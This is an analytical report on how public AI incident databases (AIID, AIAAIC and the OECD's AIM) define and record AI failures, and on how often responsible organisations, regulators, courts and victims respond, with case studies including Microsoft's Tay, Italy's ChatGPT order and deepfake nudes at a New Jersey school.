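# Who responds when deployed AI systems fail: the evidence from public incident databases

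## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they count as a response?

An AI incident database is a public collection of accounts of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. Entries include a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet and a patrol robot that kept homeless people away. Three databases are broad enough for researchers to study what happens after an AI system fails. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an edited archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is also edited and has a wider scope. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and uses software to compile entries from the news.

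All three databases rely on published material and don't investigate incidents themselves. An organisation may therefore have apologised and made repairs even if the record mentions neither. Reporters may not have covered the response, or editors may not have added the coverage to the record.

### The aviation model and the missing investigator

Sean McGregor began the work that became AIID in late 2018, taking the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which systematically record their failures and learn from them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes with AI because nobody had built a shared record of what went wrong. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, also cites as a model the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list from computer security, which gives each publicly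 known software flaw an identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses "incident" to cover what aviation separates into accidents, which cause deaths or substantial damage, and incidents, which only raise the risk of an accident. In an example from AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, a cockpit fire is an incident in aviation if the crew quickly puts it out, and an accident if it burns them. According to AIID, aviation's incident archive is partly responsible for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

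After an airliner crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines the wreckage and flight recorders, can subpoena documents and witnesses, and publishes its findings. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incident databases have no comparable investigators and depend mainly on the trade and news media. They cite one exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators investigated it because it was a transport accident, and a researcher could therefore identify twenty-four separate sources of risk from the published accounts. Most incidents in AIID have no official investigation report to draw on.

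The lack of an investigator limits the study of responses at least as much as the study of causes. An investigator can ask an airline what it changed and then check, but an AIID editor can read only what a company chose to publish or what a journalist or court recorded.

Aviation also has a voluntary channel, which supplements compulsory investigation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes this channel, a NASA reporting system for aviation staff that merges several reports of one event and warns users that its reports cannot show how often such events happen. McGregor explains that liability gives AI companies a reason to volunteer little, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain a frank written account of how a product hurt someone in court.

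### How each database builds a record

Anyone can send AIID a link through a web form, and editors review it before it enters the archive. Most submitters have sent a single report, but a handful have sent hundreds. Richards and colleagues found that the most prolific submitters are current or former editors.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes the word "alleged" because AIID does not judge whether the claims are true. Editors leave out a story if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that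 detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Editors classify hazards that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the backlog of such material in the review queue two years after the database launched.

AIID separates reports from incidents. A report is one source document. An incident is the editors' short, numbered account of an event, and every report about that event is linked to it. A document about a later lawsuit, recall or apology becomes another report on the original incident. In the manual's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a regulator later investigates, and the regulator's notice is added to the existing record. This rule makes AIID the most useful of the three for studying responses, because it keeps the aftermath with the failure, provided that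 somebody submits it.

Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of 10 March 2025. By 19 September 2026, the serial numbers on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports. The real totals are probably a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

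AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. People submit cases through a form titled *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. They describe the event and its impact, say when it happened or escalated, name the system and the organisations that developed, operated or deployed it, and link to trusted coverage. The form has no question about what the organisation did afterwards. Reviewers check each submission against a user guide. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from AIAAIC.

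AIM hardly involves people at all. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same happening. AIM retrieves the clusters that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
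2. A small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles too, and the most common label among them overrides the cluster's first one.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm and the country, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
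5. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest in wording or meaning to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them belongs with it.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards when its latest entries were dated 1 December 2026. That total does not measure harm done, since the hazards listed for that day included a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. The OECD also does not verify the articles behind the entries.

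AIM can miss later responses because it collects articles about an event for only four days, and the model writes the summary when the event is first entered. An apology on the second day may be included, but a fine two years later will not be added to the old entry, and the OECD warns that late articles are likely to appear as separate events. When New Mexico sued the company xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok allegedly generated, the suit got its own AIM entry, dated 1 December 2026. An AIID editor would look for the record of the images and attach the suit to it. The explanations attached to AIM's entries also mention a class called "complementary information", for articles mainly about responses or updates to past incidents. These articles do not count as incidents.

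One event can therefore appear in all three databases, and more than once in AIM. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used one article from each of 9,705 entries and kept duplicates across databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) instead pooled the records and merged duplicates. It first joined records that shared an AIID number or an article URL. It then grouped others that were dated within 45 days of each other and had similar distinctive words in their titles and summaries, and used a language model to identify which of them reported the same incident. Following AIID, it treated later investigations, fines and recalls as part of the original event.

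The response rate can depend heavily on whether we count records or incidents. Suppose one failure has one AIID record and four AIM entries, and only the AIID record mentions an apology. The response rate is then 20% if we count records and 100% if we count incidents.

### One AIID record, field by field

Atherton and McGregor use a law firm's mistake as a running example. In the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. Under version 2 of the manual, dated 1 October 2026, an editor would fill in the record as follows.

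The title describes the event cautiously and in the past tense. The incident date is the day of the filing, because the filing is the harmful event. The manual's example of good evidence for a date is a document stating that an erroneous motion was "filed with the Court on April 9, 2026". If editors can't establish the day of an event, they use the date of the first known harm, then the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and finally the date of an article.

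The alleged developer is whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the AI technology. If the firm has not disclosed which tool it used, the editor must name no company rather than guess from the firm's clients or from what most people use. The alleged deployer is whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system in the real setting. In this incident that is Sullivan & Cromwell, which also gets the general tag "law firms". The harmed parties are the participants in the case and, where the sources support it, the bankruptcy court. Another field records the class of system implicated, such as AI-assisted legal drafting systems. A description of about 500 characters summarises the incident, and linked reports provide the evidence. In Richards and colleagues' data, the number of reports per incident ranges from 1 to 58.

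Here, "responsible organisation" means a developer or deployer named in a record, and implies no judgement of legal fault. The manual's definition of a deployer also covers scammers and attackers. For example, Incident 884 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), on an alleged Russian disinformation effort against American candidates, lists the military intelligence agency GRU as both developer and deployer. The MIT tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID's incidents, tags about half of them as intentionally caused. A response rate across the whole archive therefore combines companies that might respond with culprits who never would.

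Most of the aftermath has no field of its own. Editors can mark a report as a response, and AIID's pages on each organisation list those responses. But the manual provides no separate field for:

- who acted after the incident, and on what date
- what they did, and whether it worked
- when the harm ended
- whether anyone received compensation
- who discovered the failure, and when

Such facts can still enter a record in three places. The linked reports may include them. The description may mention an important immediate response, though Atherton and McGregor tell editors usually to leave out "every later development". An editor may also add a dated line to the notes, but this is "always optional" under the manual. If the law firm replaced its motion a week later, an editor could record the date or omit it and still follow the rules.

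Adding a field for when the harm ended would not always help. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and it is just as hard to say when the harm stopped, since many of the children went into foster care.

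### What AIID counts as a response

AIID tried to fill part of this gap on 15 December 2022, when *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a form for organisations involved in an incident to submit their own accounts. AIID again borrowed from computer security, where companies have established practices for reporting attacks on themselves. To encourage companies to take part, it planned to praise those that did on its website. Few official responses have followed.

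The AI Incident Database defines a response narrowly. *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes it as a public, official statement about an incident in the archive from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. The statement should typically explain what happened and why, what the organisation has done or will do to remedy it, and how it will prevent a repeat. In 2023, editors began tagging reports that met the definition. Richards and colleagues require at least a proactive and direct acknowledgement of the incident, so a spokesperson's reply to a reporter's question would seem not to qualify.

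AIID illustrates the definition with a statement by Facebook. A large network of pages, groups and fake accounts linked to The BL, an American media outlet, had reportedly got past Facebook's moderation systems to push political narratives. The fake accounts used faces generated by a neural network. Facebook announced that it had removed 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts originating in Vietnam and the United States, and explained that the people behind them had coordinated and misrepresented who they were. AIID accepted this as a clear account of the event and its containment, but found no details on preventing a recurrence.

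The example fits the definition badly because Facebook did not run the fake accounts. AIID acknowledges this but argues that a platform's duty to protect its users is enough. Facebook would fit the definition if it were treated as the deployer of the moderation systems that failed, but AIID does not argue this. Schwartz's announcement had used looser wording, inviting responses from entities "directly or indirectly involved". Editors therefore had to judge whether a platform's statement about someone else's misuse counted as a response, a question that often comes up with deepfakes and scams.

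AIID's other example is from July 2016, when a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The company published its version of events with an apology and described how it was settling the matter with those involved. AIID noted that Knightscope also gave few details about prevention, so both examples lacked part of what a full response should contain.

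In version 2 of the manual, Atherton and McGregor redefine a response as a concrete action that someone takes because of the incident. That can be a regulator, court, insurer or victim as well as the developer or deployer. They list six types of response: containment, correction, investigation, accountability, redress and governance change. A court's fine now counts, which it did not under the 2022 definition, and a company statement that only expresses concern no longer does. Any count of AIID responses should therefore state which definition it uses, and totals from before and after October 2026 may not be comparable.

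### Five meanings of "response"

Much of the confusion goes away if one asks which of five things took place.

| Kind of response | What it means | Example | AIID's 2022 definition | AIID's 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The responsible organisation publicly accepts that the incident occurred | Knightscope's statement on the collision | Required | Not enough alone, though an apology counts as redress |
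| Containment | Someone stops the harm from continuing | Facebook removes the fake accounts | Counts only as part of an official statement | Containment |
| Correction | Someone repairs the output, the system or the way people use it | A law firm replaces a faulty motion | Counts only as part of an official statement | Correction or governance change |
| Compensation | Someone makes good the victims' loss | A refund or payment for medical care | Counts only as part of an official statement | Redress |
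| Outside enforcement | A court, regulator or police force investigates, compels or punishes | A fine or a prosecution | Does not count | Investigation or accountability |

An official response, in the strict sense, is a public acknowledgement that the responsible organisation makes on its own initiative. Remediation consists of containment, correction and compensation. Each of the five can happen without the others. A company can settle with a victim without admitting anything, in which case the manual tells editors to keep calling the wrongdoing alleged. A company can also repair a system without announcing it, and a press-based record will then probably show no response.

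A single AIM entry from 1 December 2026 records several kinds of response. People had used AI tools, and in some cases copying and pasting, to uncover masked information in parole records published by South Korea's Ministry of Justice, which exposed the personal data of 507 people for more than a year. According to the summary, the ministry deleted the files (containment), apologised (acknowledgement) and strengthened its data protection (correction). The summary has nothing about payments to the 507 people or a penalty for the ministry, but a language model wrote it from the first few days of coverage, when it was probably too early for either.

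## How often does the responsible organisation answer publicly?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) contains very few official responses. When Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025, its editors had been tagging responses for just over two years and had tagged 163 of the 4,743 reports, in 48 of the 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues judged that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet AIID's definition of a response, which left five official statements from a developer or deployer.

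The count includes only statements that somebody found and submitted to AIID and that an editor then accepted and tagged. Statements can be lost at each step, and nobody has measured how many are. We therefore cannot conclude from these data that companies almost never answer for AI failures in public.

### What the editors tagged

Richards and colleagues sorted all 962 incidents by developer, deployer and type of victim, then read the 638 reports attached to the 48 tagged incidents. Finally, they grouped similar incidents, such as Tesla crashes or deepfake scams, and looked for differences between those that drew a response and those that did not.

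Seven of the 48 incidents had five or more tagged reports, which is odd because a company might publish only one or two official statements about an incident. One incident had 28 tagged reports, and another, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, had 21. Those two accounted for 30% of all the tags, while 25 incidents had only one each.

Reactions from outside actors explain much of this. Editors set out to tag official statements but began to tag what victims, legislators and other concerned people said and did. For instance, after advertisers used a deepfake of the actor Tom Hanks, the recorded response was Hanks describing discussions about whether people's faces and voices should be their intellectual property. All 23 incidents with more than one tagged report included reactions from people who bore no responsibility for the failure. The record named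 no developer or deployer in 29% of the tagged incidents, so AIID had nobody to expect an official response from.

Other tagged reports quoted the responsible organisation, but only because a journalist or regulator had approached it. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, a spokesperson for its publisher said that an outside company had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. When hospital researchers found that Epic Systems' sepsis-prediction algorithm made significantly more errors than advertised, a company spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Richards and colleagues call such statements indirect acknowledgements, and found that organisations often used them to blame a third party or the user.

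The 97% depends on whether these replies should count, which is debatable. The AI Incident Database's definition requires a public, official statement but not an unprompted one, though the database mentions proactivity as a benefit of responding. Richards and colleagues do require the statement to be unprompted, with good reason, since a quote in a newspaper may show only that a reporter called. Still, a spokesperson's reply on the record is public and arguably official. Counting such replies would lower the 97% by an unknown amount, because Richards and colleagues do not say how many of the 158 rejected reports were replies rather than outside reactions.

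### What Microsoft, Knightscope and Google published

Microsoft's chatbot Tay began tweeting racist, sexist and antisemitic comments within 24 hours of its launch. Peter Lee, a corporate vice-president, responded with a blog post titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Lee wrote that Microsoft had run user studies and, once comfortable with the results, wanted a much larger group of users, for which Twitter was "the logical place". Richards and colleagues object that Lee used an uncontroversial point, that a company learns by gradually widening its circle of users, to justify going straight to a massive one. The post promised to "iterate" on the technology but, in their reading, did not explain what Microsoft would do differently.

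Microsoft went further than its promise to iterate. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lists Tay among the products that companies withdrew permanently, after several attempts to repair it had failed. A company can therefore take drastic action even when its public statement is vague, and Microsoft's blog post alone leaves out the more important part of its response.

After its security robot ran into a toddler at a Californian shopping centre, Knightscope used the trade media to publish what Richards and colleagues describe as its first field incident report. The passage AIID quotes is largely a defence of the product. In it, the company said its robots had covered over 25,000 miles and worked for over 35,000 hours without a reported incident. It also said each robot carried nearly 30 sensors and could detect its surroundings from less than an inch away to more than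 300 feet. Such good sensors make the collision more puzzling. The full report included an apology, but little about preventing another collision.

Google's statement had the least substance. Its Gemini chatbot had generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis, possibly because Google had overcorrected for bias. The company posted on X that Gemini was "offering inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and that it was working on a fix. It said that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing, but conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark" here. Richards and colleagues note that the post contained no explicit apology. Their criticism applies only to this post, not to everything Google published on the subject.

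In all three cases, Richards and colleagues observe, the company had little room to deny what had happened. The companies said they intended to learn, but didn't say what they were learning or what they would change. They may have spoken because they couldn't deny the facts. Three cases can't establish that, and a proper test would also need incidents in which a company had just as little room for denial and stayed quiet.

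Richards and colleagues discuss only these three incidents and do not list all five official statements. Their appendix mentions two more statements that look similar, which would bring the total to five. One is a blog post about improved safeguards for Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had hallucinated in long conversations. The other is a set of tweets in which a start-up suggested ideas for better safeguards after people had abused deepfakes of celebrities' voices. But the archive also holds Facebook's announcement about the fake accounts linked to The BL, which AIID gives as an example of a response. That makes at least six candidates for the five. Perhaps Richards and colleagues left Facebook out because it had not created the accounts, or perhaps they classed one of the others as indirect. With only five statements, one borderline decision changes the count by a fifth.

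### The percentages and what they measure

Richards and colleagues' paper gives several figures that a reader could mistake for the rate at which companies respond.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 163 tagged reports out of 4,743 reports | 3.4% | The share of documents that editors tagged, whoever was responding |
| 48 tagged incidents out of 962 incidents | 5.0% | The share of incidents with at least one tagged document |
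| 5 official statements out of 163 tagged reports | 3.1% | How often a tagged document met the definition |
| 5 official statements out of "64 reports" | 7.8% | Unclear |
| Incidents with responses among those added since the response initiative began | 5.8% | The same as the 5.0%, but for newer records |

The 3.4% depends heavily on how much journalists write. AIID held about five reports for each incident, so even if every incident had drawn one official statement and the archive had held them all, those statements would have made up only about 20% of the reports. Richards and colleagues describe the 3.4% as a share of the reports submitted since tagging began, but the calculation gives 3.4% only if it counts every report in the archive, including those from before 2023.

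Counting incidents avoids the distortion caused by heavy coverage, but the 5.0% includes incidents in which only victims or legislators reacted. The 3.1% reflects how editors applied tags, not how companies behaved. If editors removed the tags from every outside reaction, the 3.1% would rise sharply even if no company had made a new statement.

Richards and colleagues use the number 64 once, without explanation, when they introduce the official responses. Elsewhere they write 5/163. The 97% also fits a total of 163, since 158 rejected reports out of 163 is 97%, whereas 59 out of 64 would be 92%. The 64 is therefore probably a mistake or left over from an earlier count.

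They don't give the numbers behind the 5.8% either, but if 5.8% of the newer incidents have a tagged response and 5.0% of all incidents do, the share among older incidents must be below 5.0%. Companies may have become more forthcoming, or editors may tag new material as it arrives and only sometimes go back to older records, as they did for Tay.

The share of incidents with an official statement is a closer measure of how often responsible organisations answer publicly. The five statements cover between three and five incidents, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the archive. Excluding the 9.4% of incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known hardly changes this share. But it includes only statements that editors had tagged.

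### Statements outside the tags

Editors can tag a document that is not an official response, or fail to tag one that is. Richards and colleagues checked thoroughly for wrongly applied tags, but they describe no comparable search for missing ones among the other 4,105 reports, which belong to the 914 incidents without a tag. Editors applied the tag loosely where they did use it, so they probably overlooked some official statements too.

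Other statements may never have reached the archive. One prolific AIID submitter told Richards and colleagues about searching for reports on an incident until new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. Someone working this way could easily skip a short company post that newspapers had already quoted. Statements in languages other than English are even more likely to be missing, because nearly all of the material comes from English-language media.

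Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to prefer a primary public document, such as a company's own disclosure, as the first source for a new record. This should help capture official statements, but the instruction dates from October 2026, so it cannot have affected a count made in March 2025. They also warn researchers that AIID probably over-represents prominent companies and spectacular events, which may skew the count in the opposite direction from the missing statements. Famous companies with embarrassing failures face more pressure to comment than obscure companies whose failures hardly anyone noticed, so the response rate across all AI failures could be lower than the rate across publicised ones.

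Xiao and colleagues got a very different result by analysing the coverage of incidents instead of relying on tags. They collected the summaries and linked articles for all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, the other large edited repository. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to identify who had done what after each incident. They found public statements by the party responsible for the harm in 541 incidents, or 51%. AI companies made statements in 489 of these and users of the systems in 76, with some overlap.

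That is roughly a hundred times the share of AIID incidents with an official response, and most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Xiao and colleagues include denials, justifications and replies to critics, and note that the statements typically followed media scrutiny, legal threats or public backlash. One of their examples is Air Canada, which acknowledged that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update it. They also count Tesla, which answered a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that suggested driver error, and the start-up Moodbeam, which defended its emotional monitoring of employees as a way to support remote workers. AIID's editors would have little reason to record the Tesla and Moodbeam statements as acknowledgements of a failure.

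The 51% figure also has weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of human coders on 200 incidents and found it right 87% of the time about actions and 79% about who had taken them. The sample contained only 20 incidents for each type of action, too few to show much about how well the model recognises public statements in particular. AIAAIC also covers controversies in which no system malfunctioned, and companies may have more reason to defend themselves in those cases. An entry without a statement shows only that the model found none in the summary and linked articles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* has the same limitation, since its label "No mitigation taken" is based on a language model's reading of a single article.

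Together, the two studies suggest that companies often comment once an AI failure is in the news but seldom publish an official account unprompted. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Establishing it would require sampling incidents with an identifiable company behind them and searching that company's website, social media accounts and regulatory filings for each one, which neither study did.

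### Since March 2025

Nobody appears to have published a newer count of AIID's tagged responses. McGregor (2026) told a May workshop at the US standards institute NIST that the archive held 6,173 reports, about 30% more than Richards and colleagues had downloaded. The slides for the talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, contain no figure for responses.

A new count would also have to account for AIID's October 2026 change of definition, which could reverse many of Richards and colleagues' decisions. For example, the police investigation at the New Jersey school would now qualify, but Google's post about Gemini might not, because it contained an acknowledgement and a promise but no completed repair.

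AIID opened its response form in December 2022, and 27 months later Richards and colleagues found no response that appeared to have come directly from a developer or deployer. Other people had apparently found and added the official statements in the database. AIID allows anonymous submissions, so a company could have sent one unnoticed, but a company that wanted public credit for responding would have had no reason to submit anonymously. Organisations can still submit a response or contact AIID to discuss one.

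In June 2026, McGregor wrote that companies and governments were not sharing incident data as hoped. Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in their models, but do not label them as incidents or harm. McGregor mainly blames legal risk, which has grown. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

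McGregor thinks security incidents, in which somebody attacks an AI system, are commercially easier for companies to deal with because they already work together on product security. McGregor's slides list Tay as an example, which may help explain why Microsoft was willing to write about it. For failures in general, McGregor now advises companies to gather the information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. A company that followed this advice could repair its system thoroughly and still leave AIID with no official response to record.

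## Who acts after a failure, and what do they do?

After an AI failure makes the news, somebody usually acts, but often not the organisation responsible. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Evgenija Popchanovska and five colleagues searched 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID) for reported actions and found at least one in 1,136 of them, or 94.7%. Richards and colleagues had found only five official statements from developers or deployers in the same database. Both results can be true because Popchanovska's team counted any step by anyone, including a victim's lawsuit, a police investigation or a company's promise.

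### How the study sorted the responses

The study used 9,705 entries, of which 7,027 came from the OECD's monitor, AIM, and the rest from AIID and AIAAIC. For each entry, the team took the first article linked in the database and had the language model GPT-5-mini list every explicit step that anyone had taken in response to the incident. The model produced nine statements from an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, including that YouTube had apologised, removed more than 50 channels and stopped running ads on over 3.5 million videos.

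The model returned "No mitigation taken" for 2,803 articles, meaning that the article either described no AI incident or reported no response to one. The team lost another nine entries to a formatting fault, which left 6,893 to classify. The model gave each of these up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response.

Researchers at MIT had already compiled 23 of the types from existing frameworks for managing AI risk. Those frameworks set out what an organisation can plan in advance, such as audits or staged releases, so they do not cover prosecutions or flat denials. The team had the model group the extracted actions, compared the groups with MIT's list by hand and added nine types. Seven of them make up four new categories: restriction or withdrawal of the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial or avoidance. The other two are investigation of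 the incident, and training or support for the people involved.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 375 extracted statements from 100 random articles against the articles themselves and judged 325 (86.7%) faithful. Most of the rest omitted a hedge or an attribution, which can make a company's claim about its own conduct read as fact. The errors were concentrated in non-English articles. All 26 "No mitigation taken" verdicts in the sample were correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 10%.

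Two people also labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices. The team measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

J = (labels that both raters chose) / (labels that at least one of them chose)

If one rater chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chooses "lawsuit" and "compensation", they share one label out of three, so J is 0.33. Over the whole sample, J was 0.66 between the two people, 0.76 between the model and one of them, and 0.81 between the model and the other. The two people chose exactly the same labels for only 27% of the entries, partly because one used 1,265 labels and the other used 1,083.

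The model therefore labels about as consistently as people do. But the annotators read the statements it extracted rather than the articles, so they couldn't notice actions it had missed. The annotators and the model also worked from only the names of the 32 types, without the team's definitions. High agreement means they understood the names in similar ways, which may differ from what the team meant.

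### What the articles report

The table shows the share of classified entries with each response type the team added. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest share across the three databases, and one entry can count in several rows.

| Kind of response | Share of classified entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% | A judge fines lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented |
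| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Microsoft examines the impact after its AI researchers accidentally expose internal data |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% | OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy |
| Financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% | Technology companies stop selling facial recognition to police |
| Training or support | 10.8–16.5% | Character.AI hires safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
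| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% | A company publicly rejects responsibility |

Legal and regulatory action is prominent partly because journalists report lawsuits and fines far more readily than a company's internal repairs. The percentages also exclude entries in which the model found no action. The model found an action in 94.7% of AIID entries, 82.4% of AIAAIC entries and only 64.7% of AIM entries.

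Courts or police acted in 24.5% of AIM's classified entries and 22.4% of AIID's. As a share of all the entries that the team imported, the figures are 15.8% for AIM and 21.1% for AIID, which reverses the order. Neither calculation fairly compares how often failures lead to court, since AIM also lists hazards.

Investigation is the most common type of response in all three databases, but we can't tell how often companies investigate their own failures. The team intended this category to cover retrospective analyses of causes, such as a company's internal review, and meant to count police and regulatory investigations as legal action. However, the model received only the words "Incident Investigation", and the scheme has no separate field for who acted. An entry with this label may therefore involve a company's engineers, the police or both.

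Similarly, the restriction label doesn't show whether a company withdrew a feature voluntarily or because a regulator forced it to.

The labels also cover actions that may never have happened. The team counted announced plans together with completed actions because news articles often describe both in the same language. Some entries contain general advice instead of a response. Of the eight items extracted from one entry, six were advice on avoiding phishing, such as checking the addresses of messages and websites. The team warns that a reported response might not have happened as described, and might not have worked if it did.

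### Denial and silence

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* puts denial and avoidance in one category, separate from the other 31 types, which it treats as attempts to reduce harm. It defines denial as when the party mainly responsible publicly rejects responsibility, disputes that any harm occurred or refuses to correct it, and avoidance as when that party doesn't respond, delays unduly or conceals a harm it knows about.

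The separation rests on two theories from outside AI. In crisis communication, Timothy Coombs distinguishes organisations that deny a problem, play it down or make amends, and expects their choice to depend on how much responsibility the public assigns to them. In safety engineering, Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, regulators constrain companies, companies constrain their systems, and information about problems must travel back up so that each level can correct the one below. On this view, a company that denies a harm delays the information that regulators and courts need, and the harm lasts longer. That is plausible, but the team did not measure whether harm lasted longer after a denial.

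The model applied the denial label to only 288 entries, but silence is almost certainly far more common than that. Journalists seldom write an article because a company has said nothing. Some articles do mention that a company ignored questions, but the model was instructed to extract explicit steps, which excludes silence. The available label, "Denial & Defensive Based Actions", also doesn't mention silence or delay.

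A company that never replied to anyone would therefore tend to be listed under "No mitigation taken". If a victim sued it, the entry would probably get a label for the lawsuit, and the company's silence would not be counted. The team also meant to file a company's legal defence under court action instead of denial, so some open denials are not counted either.

The label is not very reliable even for open denials. In the sample of 300 entries, the model applied it to 25 and one annotator to 32, but both applied it to only 15 of the same entries. The only type with less agreement between them was conflict-of-interest protections. The other annotator agreed with the model much more closely. One entry got the label because an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you," which is dismissive but doesn't deny anything.

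### The Italian regulator and ChatGPT

In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* traces what followed through two database entries.

Italy's data protection authority acted first. It ordered OpenAI to immediately suspend its processing of Italian users' data, opened an investigation, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy but said it believed it complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company fixed several of the violations the authority had identified and restored the service in spring 2023. The authority continued to investigate.

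The regulator took enforcement action, while the company contained the failure and partly corrected it. The team's summaries of the two entries don't mention compensation for the people whose conversations or payment details had leaked. The labels record a regulatory order and a restriction but omit the most useful fact about the case, that the order led to the restriction.

OpenAI's statement about the GDPR is harder to classify. The team treats it as an example of institutional posturing, its term for responses about blame and reputation that leave the system unchanged. Under the team's rules, the denial label does not apply when an organisation disputes specific technical claims while making corrections, but does apply when it issues a public denial and makes partial corrections. Either rule could fit a company that says it has obeyed the law while changing its product to satisfy a regulator.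 Even if the statement counts as denial, it did not stop OpenAI from complying, so denial need not delay repair when a regulator can order a service to stop.

Neither database entry covers the whole case. An article in AIID reports the order, the block and OpenAI's defence, but not the restoration of ChatGPT, which is reported in an article in AIM.

### Fake nude images at Westfield High School

Boys at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, and no regulator could have ordered a quick correction. Richards and colleagues chose this incident, number 597 in AIID, as their case study because its reports cover so many actors.

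According to a lawsuit one family later filed, a boy at Westfield High School copied photos of several girls from social media in the summer of 2023. He used an AI app to turn them into explicit images, which he shared in a Snapchat group. Some of the girls told school administrators in October.

*Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes a school's response that upset some of the people it was meant to help. Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old victim, said that administrators quietly took boys aside for questioning but summoned the girls by name over the intercom. The principal emailed parents about "widespread misinformation" and a "very serious incident", and wrote that the school believed all the images had been deleted. The district said it had investigated immediately, consulted the police and offered group counselling. Mani's mother, Dorota, said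 administrators had told her that the accused boy was suspended for one or two days. The district would not discuss discipline, citing student confidentiality.

One parent wrote to the other parents asking them to join in demanding a better response, and a group of parents wrote an account of their dealings with the school. Some parents filed harassment complaints. At a school board meeting in March 2024, five months after the girls had come forward, Dorota Mani said parents had still not received an official report. One family other than the Manis sued the boy and his parents.

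The police opened an investigation but recovered no images, which made it difficult to establish who had made them. According to the complaint in the family's lawsuit, the families learned in January 2024 that there would be no local charges, because the police could not use the information the school had gathered and potential witnesses had not cooperated. If that is right, the school's handling of the matter limited what the police could do. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 later reported that none of the boys had faced criminal charges.

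By early December 2023, the Manis were campaigning for better protection for victims, according to *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections* (Hadero, 2023). Francesca Mani set up a website and a charity and went to Washington, where two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing AI-generated intimate images without consent.

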